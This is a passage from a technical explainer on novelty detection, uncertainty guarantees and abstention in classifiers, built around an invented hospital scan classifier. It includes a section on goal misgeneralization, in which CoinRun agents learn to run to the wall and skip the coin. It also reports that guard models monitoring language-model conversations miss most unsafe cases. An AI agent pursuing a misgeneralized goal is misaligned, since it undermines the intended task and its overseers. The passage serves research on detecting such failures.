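Developers can get around this if they have a pile of unlabelled data that contains some novel inputs. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2022), in *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories*, assume a clean sample of familiar inputs and a contaminated sample in which a known fraction α is novel. Let F₀(t), F_m(t) and F_a(t) be the shares of familiar, contaminated and novel inputs that score at or below t. Since the contaminated sample is a mixture, F_m = (1 − α)F₀ + αF_a, and therefore

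F_a(t) = (F_m(t) − (1 − α)F₀(t)) / α.

This is the miss rate at threshold t. The developers can now estimate it without identifying any novel inputs. They choose the highest threshold with an acceptable miss rate.

Suppose a fraction α = 10% of a hospital's recent scans show diseases that are not on the hypothetical classifier's list. At some threshold, 90% of the clean scans and 81.5% of the recent ones score at or below it. The estimated miss rate is then (0.815 − 0.9 × 0.9)/0.1 = 5%, and the false alarm rate is 10%. The miss rate estimate is sensitive to small errors because dividing by α magnifies them. If the true share of recent scans at or below the threshold were 82.5%, the miss rate would be 15%.

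The sample therefore has to be large. Liu and colleagues prove that the true miss rate is at most ε above the target, with probability at least 1 − δ, if each sample has more than

½ ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))) × (1/ε)² × ((2 − α)/α)²

cases. For α = 10%, ε = 5% and 95% confidence, this comes to about 315,000 scans in each sample. For α = 1%, it is about 35 million. The formula is pessimistic, and in their experiments samples of around 10,000 usually came close to the target of 95% detection. False alarm rates depended on how well the score separated the classes, and ranged from 0.06% to 85% across six standard datasets.

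If the developers know only a ceiling on α, they can use the ceiling instead, provided that novel inputs tend to score higher than familiar ones. The guarantee still holds, but there will be more false alarms. In the example, using a ceiling of 20% would raise the estimated miss rate at the same threshold from 5% to 47.5%, so the developers would have to lower the threshold substantially. On the six datasets, overestimating α by one percentage point or less raised the false alarm rate by up to 25 percentage points.

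The ceiling must come from outside knowledge, such as an expert's review of a random sample, because some novel inputs may look exactly like familiar ones and the scores alone would not reveal them. Future novel inputs must also come from the same distribution as those in the contaminated sample, though their frequency may change. This assumption is reasonable for a survey of river insects, where the same unlisted species keep turning up, but not for a disease that first appears next year. Liu and colleagues say that such a guarantee makes no sense against an adversary.

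A second way to bound misses is to calibrate on examples of failure. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues tune systems that warn of danger, such as an imminent collision. A prediction model gives each situation a safety score, and the developers collect the scores of past situations that turned out to be unsafe. If they have 19 such scores, the system warns unless a new situation scores as safer than all 19. If the new situation is unsafe and exchangeable with the others, it has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring as the safest, so the miss rate is at most 5%.

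The team recommends about 30 unsafe examples for a 5% miss rate, to avoid too many needless warnings. This 5% is an average over possible sets of examples. Showing with 95% confidence that one particular system misses at most 5% would take more examples, since a fixed system that caught all 30 would still have an upper bound of 9.5% on its miss rate.

On real driving data with 50 to 70 unsafe examples, the miss rate stayed within the bound and false alarms were well below 1%. For a robot picking up objects, the false alarm rate was 11% at a 5% miss rate and 4% at a 10% miss rate. Failures can still cluster, because several moments in the same drive are alike. Luo and colleagues consider this a minor concern for an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but a larger one for a company with a fleet. The method also covers only the kinds of failure already in the collection.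 A hospital could use it to catch more scans of a disease that the classifier is known to miss, but not scans of an unknown disease.

### AUROC and the false positive rate at 95%

The AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds, so it doesn't show how a detector performs at the threshold in use. Researchers therefore also report the false positive rate at 95% detection, or FPR@95. Zhang and colleagues treat novel inputs as the positive class, so their FPR@95 is the share of familiar inputs that raise an alarm when the detector catches 95% of novel ones. Lee and Kang treat familiar inputs as the positive class. They set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar inputs, and their FPR@95 is the share of novel inputs the detector accepts. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) also uses this second convention. That convention is closer to practice because developers can set the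 threshold with familiar data alone.

A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many novel inputs. If the scores of familiar and novel inputs follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.94 that falsely flags 5% of familiar inputs misses about 29% of novel ones.

A third measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends partly on precision, the share of alarms that are correct. Precision depends on how common novel inputs are in the test, and they are far more common in benchmarks than in most deployments. One test in the ImageNet benchmark uses 45,000 familiar images and 49,000 novel ones. A detector that flagged 95% of the novel images and 5% of the familiar ones would have a precision of 95% there.

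### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the same detector runs in a hospital where one scan in 1,000 is novel. Of 100,000 scans, 100 are novel, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also raises an alarm on 5% of the 99,900 familiar scans, or 4,995. Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, or 1.9%, are real. At 1,000 scans a day, the hospital would get about 50 false alarms and one real one daily.

Still, an alarm makes a scan about 19 times as likely to be novel as it was before. Whether this is worth a radiologist's time depends on what happens after an alarm and how much harm a miss does. Precision rises quickly as novel inputs become more common. If 5% of scans are novel, as in the earlier example of a disease outside the classifier's list, half of the alarms are correct.

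Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also makes the detector miss more novel scans. With the bell curves above and an AUROC of 0.94, lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1% reduces detection to about 19%. The detector would then find 19 of the 100 novel scans and raise 100 false alarms, so about 16% of alarms would be real.

### Combining scores over time

A vehicle's camera records the same fog or unknown object in many frames, so a detector can wait until several frames trigger alarms before reporting a novel input. If each frame had 95% detection and 5% false alarms, and errors were independent, requiring alarms on three of five frames would cut false alarms to 0.12% and raise detection to 99.9%. With one novel event in 1,000, 46% of alarms would then be real. The actual improvement is smaller because successive frames look alike, which makes their errors far from independent.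 If all five frames were identical, the rates would stay at 95% and 5%.

A martingale test accumulates evidence over frames without fixing their number in advance. In a simple version, a running total starts at 1 and each frame multiplies it by 0.5/√p, where p is the frame's conformal p-value. A p-value of 0.04 multiplies the total by 2.5, and a p-value of 1 halves it. Four frames in a row at 0.04 bring the total to 39, even though none of them is very unusual alone. If the input is familiar and the p-values are valid and independent, the total does not rise on average. By the argument used for barrier certificates, it then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20.

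Cai and colleagues use a more flexible form, which averages over all exponents instead of fixing one:

M = ∫₀¹ Πₖ ε pₖ^(ε−1) dε.

On several reconstructions of a single image, the formula did about as well as simply averaging the reconstruction errors. It can also be applied to successive frames.

Ordinary conformal p-values all depend on the same calibration set, which becomes a problem over long sequences. If the calibration scores happen to be slightly low, every later p-value is slightly too small, and the errors add up. Bates and colleagues analysed this effect in Fisher's test, a common way to combine p-values. For large samples, a test designed to raise false alarms 5% of the time raises them 20.5% of the time when a batch of familiar inputs is three times the size of the calibration set. Their adjusted p-values correct for the shared calibration set, but not for dependence between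 similar frames.

### Results on near and far novelty

Benchmarks divide novel inputs into near and far. For CIFAR-100, near novelty means images of other specific objects, while far novelty includes digits and textures. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too varied for this division, so Zhang and colleagues grouped its novel datasets by how hard they were to detect. The table gives Lee and Kang's averages over 11 ImageNet classifiers.

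| Score | Near: AUROC | Near: missed at 5% false alarms | Far: AUROC | Far: missed at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.77 | 73% | 0.85 | 54% |
| Energy | 0.72 | 73% | 0.79 | 57% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.76 | 77% | 0.90 | 44% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.80 | 64% | 0.92 | 34% |
| VarRatio | 0.82 | 60% | 0.94 | 29% |

Even the best score in the table misses three in five near-novel images, so the 95% detection rate assumed in the base-rate example is very optimistic. The ranking also changes with the data. On CIFAR-100, VarRatio has the highest AUROC for far novelty (0.83), but for near novelty it does slightly worse than the maximum softmax probability (0.77 against 0.78). Zhang and colleagues also found that no method was best in every test. The two scores that performed best on one standard ImageNet network did much worse on transformers.

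Vision-language models have improved detection of far novelty more than detection of near novelty. With ImageNet as the familiar data, *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.97 and an FPR@95 of 18% on textures, but an AUROC of 0.84 and an FPR@95 of 61% on NINCO, one of the near datasets.

Standard benchmarks also leave out familiar objects whose appearance has changed. When Zhang and colleagues added blurred, restyled and newly collected images of familiar classes to the ImageNet test, the near-novelty AUROC of most methods fell by more than ten points, and that of the maximum softmax probability fell from 0.76 to 0.61. A detector may therefore flag most scans from a new scanner even if the classifier labels them correctly.

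For the invented classifier, a new lung disease would probably count as near novelty. In the earlier example, 50 of every 1,000 scans were novel, and a detector that caught 40 of them brought the error rate down to 3.0%. A detector with VarRatio's average performance on near novelty would catch about 20 of them and also stop about 48 familiar scans. The error rate on the remaining scans would be about 5.2%, well above the promised 3%.

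## What novelty detectors miss

Even the best score in Lee and Kang's comparison missed most near-novel images. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that finding a better score will not be enough, because a classifier trained only on familiar classes may never have learned what distinguishes novel inputs from familiar ones.

### Unusual features and uncertain labels

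Distance scores detect unusual features, and output scores detect uncertainty between familiar labels, but neither directly detects whether an input comes from a different distribution. A classifier that separates cars from trucks needs only the features that distinguish the two, so it may confidently classify a dog as a truck if the dog shares some features with trucks.

Li and colleagues trained a small network on images of cats, trucks and aeroplanes, which it classified with 95% accuracy. They then gave it images of dogs. The network's features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, because its training had never required it to tell the two apart. The Mahalanobis score detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

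To see whether larger networks have the same problem, the team trained an "oracle" for each of four ImageNet classifiers. The oracle is a linear classifier that learns to separate familiar from novel images using the network's features and labelled examples of both. A real detector has no such examples, so the oracle's score is a rough upper limit on what any distance score could achieve, though a non-linear oracle might do better. Even the oracles made many mistakes on the harder novel images.

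Detectors also fall well short of this ceiling, because most features are irrelevant to any particular kind of novelty and add noise to the distance. When Li and colleagues used the novel images to choose which directions in feature space to keep, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for one novel dataset made detection worse on others, so developers cannot choose the right directions until they know what the novel inputs look like.

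Output scores also have trouble distinguishing ambiguous familiar images from novel ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, and a classifier is rightly unsure which one to name. Output scores separated these photographs from novel images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The classifiers were also as confident about pictures of striped textures, a novel class, as about familiar images. Across 14 networks, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, output scores missed more than 60% of novel ones on average.

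A test on text gave even higher miss rates. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another was right 96% of the time, but detectors using its output scores missed more than 90% of the examples from two other datasets. One of these datasets uses the same task and labels, so a miss there does no harm if the model still answers correctly.

### Attempts to repair the detectors

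One popular kind of novelty detector measures how much a classifier's predictions would vary if it had learned from slightly different data, for instance by training several copies and comparing them. This variation shrinks as the training set grows, and with unlimited familiar data it would disappear, even though novel inputs would still exist. In an experiment with three classes, Li and colleagues found that adding familiar data made this kind of detector worse.

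Another remedy is to add an "anything else" class and train the classifier on examples of it. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Outlier exposure, which also uses example outliers, improved detection of most new classes but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects whose appearance had changed. That loss matters to a hospital that wants its classifier to cope with a new scanner.

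Combining distance and output scores helped on only some datasets. Larger networks with more training data did better, but detection of new classes similar to the familiar ones improved slowly. Even with the largest network tested, which was trained on internet-scale data, the oracle's error was more than 5%, and the best practical detector did worse than the oracle.

### Why novel images can have higher likelihood

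Generative models can assign novel images a higher likelihood than familiar ones, although they learn the distribution of whole images and so seem to avoid the classifier's problem. This can happen even if the model is perfect.

Suppose familiar images have 1,000 pixels, each drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An image's log-likelihood under this distribution is a constant minus half the sum of its squared pixel values. For a familiar image, this sum is close to 1,000, so the log-likelihood is about 500 below the constant. Now suppose novel images have half the contrast, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Their sum is about 250, which puts their log-likelihood only about 125 below the constant. Practically every novel image therefore has a higher likelihood than every familiar one, and a detector that flags low likelihood would miss practically all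 the novel images.

The image with the highest density is a uniform grey one, which this distribution would almost never produce. Density measures probability per unit of volume, and images with a sum near 1,000 occupy far more volume than those with a sum near zero. A detector could also flag unusually high likelihoods, which would catch the low-contrast images. But it would miss an image that is blank in one half and has twice the usual variance in the other, because the sum would again be about 1,000.

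A detector needs the ratio p(x | novel) / p(x | familiar) to judge whether an image is novel, but a model of familiar images provides only the denominator. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a single measurement that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for familiar inputs and on 2 for novel ones. The correct model of the familiar data flags values far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. A wrong model, centred far below 0, flags the highest values and reaches 0.92, the highest possible AUROC for these two curves.

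The same conflict appeared in real models. Deliberately worsening the fit of bell curves to ImageNet features steadily improved detection. Among generative models trained on photographs of faces, those with a better fit were not consistently better at detecting other images.

### A no-free-lunch theorem for detection

Li and colleagues do not regard detection as inherently hopeless, since dogs and trucks are plainly different. But any detector must assume something about how novel inputs differ from familiar ones. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) show this in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* by extending the no-free-lunch theorem of learning theory. If there can be arbitrarily many kinds of input, any combination of them could be familiar and the rest novel, and each kind could be common or rare, then no fixed number of training examples is enough to learn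 a good detector in every case.

A short counting argument proves the main point. Suppose there are K equally common kinds of scan, of which a random half are familiar and the other half novel. The developers see n familiar scans, which cover s different kinds, and then test the detector on an equal mix of familiar and novel scans. Of the K − s kinds they have not seen, K/2 − s are familiar, and nothing in the data indicates which. Slightly more than half of the unseen kinds are novel, so the best policy is to flag them all. The detector is then wrong about the K/2 − s familiar ones. Each kind makes up 1/K of the test, and s is at most n, so the expected error rate is at least

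(K/2 − s)/K = 1/2 − s/K ≥ 1/2 − n/K.

This error rate is an average over all the ways of choosing the familiar half, so at least one choice must give an error rate this high. With 100,000 training scans and ten million kinds, the error rate is at least 49%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

In the proof, the kinds are unrelated, so seeing one gives no information about the others. In practice, a scan that closely resembles a familiar one is usually of a familiar kind, and detectors depend on this.

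### When detection can be learned

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) worked out which assumptions are enough to make novelty detection learnable. They first show that it cannot be learned in general if familiar and novel inputs overlap. Suppose 10% of familiar scans and 50% of novel ones are hazy, and the hazy scans all look alike. If 1% of scans are novel, flagging the hazy ones would wrongly flag 9.9% of all scans and correctly flag only 0.5%. If half are novel, it would wrongly flag 5% and correctly flag 25%. Whether to flag hazy scans therefore depends on how common novel scans are, which cannot be learned from training data that contains only familiar scans.

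Ruling out overlap between familiar and novel inputs does not guarantee that a detector can learn to tell them apart. For standard neural networks of a fixed design, Fang and colleagues prove that detection can be learned for every non-overlapping pair of distributions only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are more than 10^120,000 possible greyscale scans of 224 by 224 pixels, so the result is little help in practice.

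A more useful result applies when there are only finitely many possible familiar distributions, over a bounded range of inputs. Detection can then be learned if and only if, for each familiar distribution, a single detector is nearly the best available both on the familiar inputs and on every kind of novel input that might accompany them. Fang and colleagues conclude that developers should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere. They also find that detection can be learned when the novel images clearly differ from the familiar ones in both content and style.

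Garov and Chaudhuri refine these results by separating two meanings of "learnable". In the stronger sense, one sample size is enough for every distribution that meets the assumptions. In the weaker sense, the algorithm succeeds on each of these distributions with enough data, but the amount it needs depends on the distribution. Every result in the table is for the case where familiar and novel inputs do not overlap.

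| Further assumption | Learnable with enough data for the case at hand | Learnable with one sample size for all cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A known minimum gap between familiar and novel inputs | Yes | Yes, if familiar inputs span a limited range |
| A limit on how abruptly the density of familiar or of novel inputs can change | Yes | Yes, if familiar inputs span a limited range |
| Familiar inputs fill a convex region (one without holes or dents) | No, with two or more measurements | No, with two or more measurements |
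| A convex region and a continuous distribution of familiar inputs | Yes | No, with two or more measurements |

An extreme case explains the first row. Suppose familiar inputs can take any value between 0 and 1 except one, and every novel input has exactly that value. No finite sample of familiar inputs reveals which value is missing. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that no method can keep its expected error below α(1 − α) in every case where familiar and novel inputs don't overlap, where α is the share of novel inputs. If 10% of inputs are novel, this limit is 9%, while accepting every input gives an error of 10%.

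Novelty detection is much easier if novel inputs are always more than some distance τ from familiar ones. The detector can then accept everything within τ of a training example without ever accepting a novel input, and its false alarms become rarer as the examples fill the familiar region. But filling that region can take an enormous amount of data. With two features that each run from 0 to 1 and τ = 0.1, about 200 small squares cover the whole range, and one example in each is enough. With 20 features, the same construction needs about 10³³ cells, each with its own example. Real data usually occupy a small part of this space, which is one reason detectors can still work.

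### What detectors can do in practice

These impossibility results concern the worst case, which a hospital may never encounter. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do reasonably well on benchmarks because real data have some of the helpful properties in the table. Far novelty, for example, tends to come with a clear gap, which may be why detectors find it much more reliably than near novelty.

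In *GradPCA*, Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025) accept that no detector is best for every novel distribution. They therefore set a narrower task, finding the region that familiar inputs occupy and flagging everything outside it. This task does not depend on what the novel inputs are, but a detector built for it will miss novel inputs that fall inside the familiar region. The detector also still has to estimate that region from a network's features.

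Pretraining can teach a network features that it would not learn from its final task. A network that has learned to recognise thousands of objects can probably tell dogs from cats, even if developers later use it only for cats, trucks and aeroplanes. Seleznova and colleagues compared pairs of networks with similar accuracy, where one network in each pair had been pretrained on a large general dataset. Distance-based methods tended to do best on the pretrained networks, while methods that look for low confidence or unusual internal activity were more competitive on the others. Developers can therefore take pretraining into account when choosing a detection method.

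An imperfect detector can also be worth adding to another safeguard. A study listed by the research programme MATS examined guard models, which judge whether a language model's conversations are safe. Combining a guard model with two novelty scores raised the share of unsafe cases caught from 39% to 45%, which still left more than half undetected. The gain was larger than that from using a guard model 20 times the size.

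Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, found that outlier exposure, which trains a detector on example outliers, scored almost perfectly on standard tests with small images but performed poorly on larger ones. They attribute most of its earlier success to training outliers that resembled the test outliers. They also found it hard to collect outliers for large and varied datasets that represent everything a system might meet.

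Many benchmarks also change the class and the appearance of images at the same time. A detector that responds only to a different style of photograph can get credit for recognising a new class. When Wang and colleagues tested the two changes separately, scores that depend on the overall size of a network's features, such as energy, performed best. But in Lee and Kang's comparison, energy did worse than the maximum softmax probability. Seleznova and colleagues note that results can vary even between networks with the same design and training data, so a high benchmark score is weak evidence of how well a detector will work on a different network.

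The case for detectors is therefore fairly strong for far novelty, and for near novelty when pretraining has covered similar distinctions. A disease that first appears next year is much harder to detect. General pretraining may happen to provide a feature that reveals it, but developers cannot check this in advance.

### Agents that learned the wrong goal

A situation can also be novel because familiar objects appear in a new arrangement. CoinRun is a video game in which an agent must reach a coin while avoiding enemies. During training the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learns to collect it about 95% of the time. When researchers move the coin, the agent runs past it to the right-hand wall, still jumping gaps and dodging enemies competently. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the same failure in a maze, where an agent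 trained to find cheese in the upper right corner kept going to that corner after the cheese had moved.

More varied training can prevent this. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level during training was enough for the agent to find it anywhere in the level. But developers have to know which detail to vary, and a detector is meant to catch changes in the details they overlooked.

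In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether novelty detectors could detect the moved coin. When a detector raised an alarm, a second agent, trained on levels with moved coins, chose the next action. Detectors based on the first agent's uncertainty mostly raised alarms at the right-hand wall, after the agent had passed the coin. Deep SVDD, a method that learns what familiar observations look like, did better than these detectors but only matched a rule that raised alarms at random moments.

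Trinh and colleagues trained two alarm rules directly on the changed levels to find out whether better detection was possible. One used the screen as input, and raised alarms on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and on none when it was absent. The other used only the first agent's internal features. It also performed well, but it raised alarms more often without the coin (13.4% of steps) than with it (6.1%), and mostly near ledges. They infer that the first agent's features do not represent the coin at all. As with the network that could not tell dogs from cats, training had not required the agent to learn the distinction.

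Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a follow-up by Pavel Czempin and colleagues in which the second agent took over for the rest of the level after an alarm. Two simple rules did best. One raised an alarm when the agent's preferred action had a low probability, and the other had a small fixed chance of raising an alarm at every step. Deep SVDD and a method that compares several networks did no better than deciding at random at the start of each level.

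The fixed-chance rule works because it is more likely to raise an alarm the longer a level lasts. With a chance of 0.5% per step, it raises an alarm in 39% of levels that last 100 steps and in 92% of those that last 500. An agent stuck at the wall therefore almost always gets help. Plaut points out that this succeeds only because going to the wall first does no harm in CoinRun. If pursuing the wrong goal were dangerous, the alarm would often come too late.

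### Testing a detector before relying on it

Developers can simulate unknown classes by leaving out known ones. The developers of the invented classifier could train five versions, each without one of the five diagnoses, and measure how well the detector catches the missing disease. They must keep that disease out of any example outliers and out of the data used to choose the score. If they use a pretrained network, they should check whether its training data included the disease.

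Evaluators should report the detection rate for each disease separately. Suppose that, at a 5% false alarm rate, the detector catches 92%, 88%, 81%, 64% and 15% of cases of five diseases left out of training. Reporting only the 68% average would hide the fact that it misses 85% of cases of one disease. A future disease could be harder to detect than any of these. If it were exchangeable with the five, the chance of that would be 1 in 6, and lowering the chance to 1 in 20 would take 19 diseases. A disease unlike any in the collection could be even harder to detect.

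The test should also measure whether alarms coincide with the classifier's errors. Suppose a new scanner produces 1,000 scans, of which the classifier misreads 30. The detector flags 600 of them, including 20 of the misread ones. It flags only 5% of scans from the old scanner, so it is good at telling the two scanners apart. But flagging 600 of the new scans at random would catch about 18 of the errors on average, so the detector barely helps a radiologist find mistakes. The CoinRun results are a good reason to include random flagging as a comparison in every test.

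When a detector misses a held-back disease, the developers can find out why by training an oracle, as Li and colleagues did, on the network's features from labelled scans of that disease. If the oracle also fails, a new score computed from the same features is unlikely to help, and the developers need a network that learns different features. If the oracle succeeds, a better score may be possible, but they should test it on the other diseases, because tuning it to one may make it worse at detecting the rest.

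## Abstaining and asking for help

When a novelty detector flags an input, the system can abstain, which means declining to answer and handing the case to a person or a safe default. Abstention also helps with inputs that are familiar but difficult, and its guarantees are strongest for those inputs.

### Trading answers for accuracy

A selective classifier combines an ordinary classifier with a rule for deciding which cases to answer. Its answer rate is the share of cases it answers. Researchers usually call this coverage, but it is unrelated to the coverage of a prediction set. Its selective risk is the error rate among the answered cases. If confidence is a good guide to correctness, raising the confidence required to answer lowers both the answer rate and the selective risk.

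How probable an answer must be before a classifier should give it depends on the penalties for errors and abstentions. C. K. Chow worked out the best rule in 1970 for the case where the true probabilities are known, according to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021). Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one and c for abstaining. If the most likely answer has probability p, giving it carries an average penalty of 1 − p, so the classifier should answer only when p is above 1 − c. If the penalty for sending a case to a radiologist is a twentieth of the penalty for an error, the classifier should answer only when p is above 95%.

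In medicine, missing a disease usually does more harm than a false alarm. Suppose a miss has a loss of 100, a false alarm 5 and a radiologist's review 2, and let q be the probability of disease. Answering "healthy" has an expected loss of 100q, and answering "disease" has an expected loss of 5(1 − q). The classifier should therefore answer "healthy" when q is below 2%, answer "disease" when q is above 60%, and refer cases in between to the radiologist.

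Real classifiers only estimate q. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for each class. But the estimates need not be exact everywhere, because, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, the classifier only has to determine which side of the threshold a case falls on.

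### Certifying the answered cases

Developers who can't quantify the harm of errors can set a target error rate instead. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives a procedure for this that works with any confidence score. Developers sort labelled held-out cases by confidence, then search for the threshold that lets the model answer the most cases while keeping the exact binomial bound on the error rate among answered cases below the target. A binary search tries about log₂ n thresholds for n cases, and the developers divide the permitted chance of a wrong guarantee among those thresholds.

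Suppose the invented classifier answers 1,700 of its 2,000 test scans at the chosen threshold and gets eight wrong. Its other 32 errors are among the 300 scans it declines. The search tries 11 thresholds, so each bound is allowed a 5%/11, or about 0.45%, chance of failing. The bound on the error rate among answered scans is then about 1.1%, compared with 2.6% when the classifier answers everything.

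Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the procedure to a CIFAR-10 network with an error rate of about 6.5%. With 99.9% confidence, they could guarantee an error rate of at most 2% while classifying 85% of images, or at most 1% while classifying 78%. They used the largest softmax probability as the confidence score. On ImageNet, this score did much better than a more elaborate one based on randomly switching off parts of the network.

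Like other bounds from held-out cases, this certificate does not cover a new kind of scan that the classifier misreads with high confidence.

### Guarantees under any covariate shift

An attacker who finds one scan that the classifier misclassifies with high confidence can submit it repeatedly, and an abstention rule fixed in advance will fail each time. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) therefore lets the abstention rule depend on a batch of unlabelled deployment cases. It allows any covariate shift but assumes that the correct labels are given by a classifier from a known family.

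They call their model PQ learning, after the training distribution P and the deployment distribution Q. The learner receives labelled cases from P and unlabelled cases from Q, and produces a classifier h and a set S of inputs to answer. With high probability, it must satisfy

P(x ∉ S for x from P) + P(x ∈ S and h(x) is wrong for x from Q) ≤ ε.

The first term limits abstentions on training-like cases, and the second limits errors in deployment. The second term is the share of all deployment cases, including unanswered ones, that the classifier gets wrong. If the classifier answers only 10% of cases and the limit is 1%, up to one in ten of its answers may be wrong.

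No method can guarantee a low abstention rate on Q, because Q may not overlap with P at all. The abstention rate on Q is at most the rate on P plus the total variation distance between P and Q. In the lung clinic, where 40% of cases moved from easy to hard, a 2% rate on P could become 42% on Q. But if no individual scan is more than three times as likely under Q as under P, the rate on Q is at most 6%.

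Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled training cases.
2. Look for a rival classifier in the same family that agrees with h on the training cases but disagrees with it on as many of the still-answered deployment cases as possible.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the deployment cases, stop answering every input on which they differ, and return to step 2.
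4. Otherwise, stop and keep the remaining answers.

Suppose a classifier uses one measurement from each scan, on a scale from 0 to 100, and disease is present exactly when the measurement falls within some unknown interval. In 1,000 training scans, the measurements range from 40 to 60 for diseased scans and are below 30 or above 70 for healthy ones. The classifier h predicts "disease" from 40 to 60. Another classifier that predicts "disease" from 30 to 70 fits the training scans equally well.

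If 250 of 1,000 scans from a new hospital fall in the two gaps and ε is 5%, Rejectron declines to answer in both gaps. Its remaining answers are all correct, because every interval that fits the training data agrees with h outside the gaps. If only 30 of the new scans had fallen in the gaps, Rejectron would have answered them and made at most 30 errors. Few future scans from the old hospital will fall in the gaps, because none of the 1,000 training scans did.

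Suppose all the training scans were healthy and spread over the whole range. If 80 of the new scans fall between 52.1 and 52.2, where no training scan fell, a rival classifier could call exactly those 80 diseased, so Rejectron declines them. Each one looks ordinary by itself, so a detector that scores scans one at a time would probably miss them.

Errors stay low because the true rule can serve as a rival. It fits all the training labels, so if h were wrong on more than a share ε of the answered deployment cases, Rejectron would have found a rival and continued. Abstentions on P stay low because Rejectron never declines a training case, and a rule simple enough to learn will give similar results on fresh cases from P.

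The amount of data needed is large. With n labelled and n unlabelled cases, Goldwasser and colleagues prove an abstention rate on P of at most ε* and an error share on Q of at most 2ε*, where

ε* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n

and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family of classifiers is. Intervals have d = 2. With 100,000 cases of each kind and 95% confidence, the limits are 4.5% and 8.9%, even for this very simple family. For a large neural network, the formula gives nothing useful. They also prove that the error must shrink with √(d/n) in the worst case, so halving it takes about four times as much data.

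The assumption that the family contains the true rule also matters. If the best classifier in the family errs on a share η of cases, no method can guarantee that errors and abstentions together stay below a constant multiple of √η. When η is 1%, √η is 10%.

### Accepting or rejecting a whole sample

Some developers may only need to know whether a classifier is safe to use at a new hospital. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) defines a model for this decision, called TDS learning. The learner either rejects the whole deployment sample or accepts it and supplies a classifier whose error rate in deployment is at most ε. It must accept with high probability when the deployment inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs.

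One of their tests compares the averages of measurements and products of several measurements between the two samples. If the averages match closely enough, a polynomial fitted to the training data is guaranteed to work on the new data. Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* that such tests can reject a whole sample because of a tiny shift, and they give versions that tolerate moderate shifts. At the lung clinic, a TDS learner might still turn away every patient, including those with easy scans, while a PQ learner could decline the hard scans individually.

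### How hard the computation is

Rejectron's search for the best rival is computationally intractable in the worst case, even for simple families. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, found a PQ-learning method that needs only a learner that can avoid one kind of error, such as false positives, when the labels are noisy. They also proved that PQ learning is at least as hard as building such a learner. An efficient PQ learner for conjunctions (rules that require several conditions at once) would therefore give an efficient way to learn any "or" of such rules, which has been an open problem for decades.

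Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved that TDS learning is no easier than PQ learning if the training distribution can be anything, even though a TDS learner makes only one decision. When a TDS learner rejects a sample, it has told the new cases apart from the old ones. This gives a weak test for individual cases, and their method combines many such tests to decide which cases to decline. An efficient TDS learner therefore yields an efficient PQ learner, so TDS learning is also hard wherever PQ learning is, even for linear classifiers.

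Researchers have found two ways around this. One is to assume a convenient training distribution. In *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026) first train a classifier, then search for a polynomial whose average over the deployment cases labelled "disease" is much larger than over the training cases with that label. They decline the cases where the polynomial takes extreme values, do the same for "healthy", and repeat. Each round removes far more of the deployment distribution than of the training distribution. For an "or" of s conjunctions on d random yes-or-no inputs, the exponent of d in the running time grows with (log s)², whereas in earlier methods the exponent was roughly √s. Medical scans do not follow any of the distributions covered by these proofs.

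The other way is to let the learner request correct answers for inputs of its own choosing before it sees the deployment cases. Klivans and colleagues show that these requests, called membership queries, allow linear classifiers to be learned efficiently for any pair of training and deployment distributions. For scans, this might mean asking radiologists to diagnose artificial images, which may not have a meaningful diagnosis.

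### Sequences of actions

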